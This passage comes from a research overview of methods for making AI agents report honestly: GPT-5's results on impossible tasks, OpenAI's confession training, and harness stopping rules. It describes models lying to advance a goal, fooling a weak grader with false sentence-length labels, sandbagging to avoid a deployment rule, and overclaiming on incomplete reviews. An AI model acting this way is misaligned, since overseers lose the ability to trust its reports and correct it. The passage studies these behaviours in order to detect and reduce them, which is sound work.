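GPT-5 did better on 10 of the 11 types of coding obstacle. On OpenAI's own labelled examples, the monitor used for the last row found 84% of deceptive responses, and 81% of its flags were correct. The new reward may not explain the whole improvement, because the two models also differ in other ways.

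The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a model should often decline to answer because they are unclear or unanswerable. GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases in which it should abstain, and o3 recognised 44%. The largest improvements were on missing images and broken tools, problems that were included in GPT-5's training. This could mean that the training transfers only partly to new situations, though the tests also differ in difficulty.

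Apollo Research found one test on which GPT-5 was less honest than o3. The prompt gave the model a goal that it could advance by reporting a false value. GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs, compared with 0% for o3. When the prompt stressed the goal, the rates rose to 21% and 1%. On other tests o3 was more deceptive, as it was on average. Training a model to admit that a tool is broken may therefore do little to reduce lies that serve a goal.

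Too many impossible tasks in training could also teach an agent to give up without trying. Suppose a share m of the tasks are impossible, and the agent cannot tell which. It earns 1 for completing a possible task or for admitting failure on an impossible one, and nothing for admitting failure on a possible one. Each attempt reduces its reward by k and succeeds on a possible task with probability s. Trying before admitting failure raises the expected reward only when (1 − m)s > k. With s = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the share of impossible tasks must stay below half. Harder tasks lower this limit, so the developer has to limit the share of impossible tasks accordingly or make them recognisable to an agent that investigates them.

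### Training agents to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that also applies to tasks that can be completed. After giving its main answer, the model receives a further message requesting a confession. In it, the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

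During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. This removes the direct penalty for honesty but leaves the incentive to cheat.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all responses, so we can't work out how often the model confessed to its violations without knowing how often it misbehaved. It would have confessed to about 91% of violations if it had misbehaved in half of its responses, but only 56% if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them.

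Another experiment tested whether the model would learn to deceive the confession grader too. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weak judge that was bad at counting scored both the letter and the confession. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge became worse at detecting violations. But the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

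*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a false solution. Cheating then earns more reward than trying to solve the problem. A false confession might also fool the same grader half the time, but a model that confesses honestly can show exactly how it cheated. If the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more than a false one.

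The argument is weaker for subtle faults. A judge can easily verify an admission that points to the evidence, but if the model confesses nothing, the judge has to find the fault itself. Suppose the judge would notice a hidden shortcut only 2% of the time but would misunderstand an honest explanation 10% of the time. If either outcome forfeits a reward of 1, the model receives 0.98 on average for staying silent and 0.90 for confessing. A much larger penalty for omissions could make confessing the better choice, if the judge sometimes finds them.

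Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to identify the instruction it had broken instead of expressing uncertainty. Results seemed to worsen on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. In many of these cases, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

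A model also can't confess a mistake it hasn't noticed. OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or unrecognised errors. An agent that wrongly believes it has checked every condition would confess nothing. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the form's questions honestly but not volunteer a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises another concern, that confession training could in theory make a model's ordinary work worse because it changes the weights used for that work. Its alternative puts honest reporting in a small add-on that stays off while the model does the main task.

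OpenAI has continued to find new forms of deception in later models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added tests for two behaviours found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which was using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 90–96% of their incomplete reviews. Unlike the impossible tasks in GPT-5's training, these reviews could be completed. The benchmark also scored the main report, which confession training does not directly reward for honesty. The results therefore don't show that either training method fails at its intended purpose, but neither can replace a check of the final report.

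### Combining the stopping rules

A harness can combine a minimum, a budget limit, a progress check and an honest exit for failure, as long as it is clear which rule takes priority. One possible procedure is:

1. Before the run, the harness saves the list of required work, the checks for each item, the minimum effort and the budget. It sets aside enough of the budget for a report.
2. If progress stops before the agent has met the minimum, the harness tells it to change its approach. If progress stops after that, the harness asks for a final report.
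3. When the agent claims completion, the harness runs the checks. If one fails, the agent receives the result and continues.
4. When the agent reports failure, the harness accepts the report once the agent has met the minimum. It accepts an earlier report if it can confirm the obstacle, for example by repeating a request that needs a missing password.
5. When only the reserved amount remains, the harness ends the work, whatever the other rules require, and produces the structured report.

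The budget has to take priority over the minimum. In the file review, if the minimum were to open all 100 files, the agent would need about $30 but have only $18. If the minimum came first, the agent would be unable to meet it and would have no honest way to stop.

Rejections should also remain available when the agent loses its history. Park and Choi recommend writing each one to a file that the agent must read at the start of its next cycle. They base this advice on the consumer website and did not test it separately.

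Researchers have tested several parts of this procedure together:

| Combination | Study | What the study leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Budget limit and a rule against repeated useless results | Zhang and colleagues | Whether the final answers were honest about the failed search |
| Budget limit and extra attempts for progress | Devarajan and colleagues | The effect of the attempt rule alone |
| Budget limit and external progress check | Park and Choi | The effect of different budgets, since every run had six cycles |
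| Minimum exploration, budget limit and AI reviewers | Kirgis and colleagues | The effect of each part, and of an exit for failure |
| Visible budget and the option to answer "None" | Liu and colleagues | Whether the option made reports more honest |
| Minimum, budget limit, progress check and exit for failure | None of the studies described here | Whether the four work together |

The interactions between these parts are untested and could change how well each one works. If the harness accepts weak evidence of an obstacle, an agent can avoid the minimum by reporting failure. If it requires too much evidence, an agent with an impossible task may find it easier to claim success, especially when the completion check is weak. The checks on reports of failure and success therefore need to be about equally strict.
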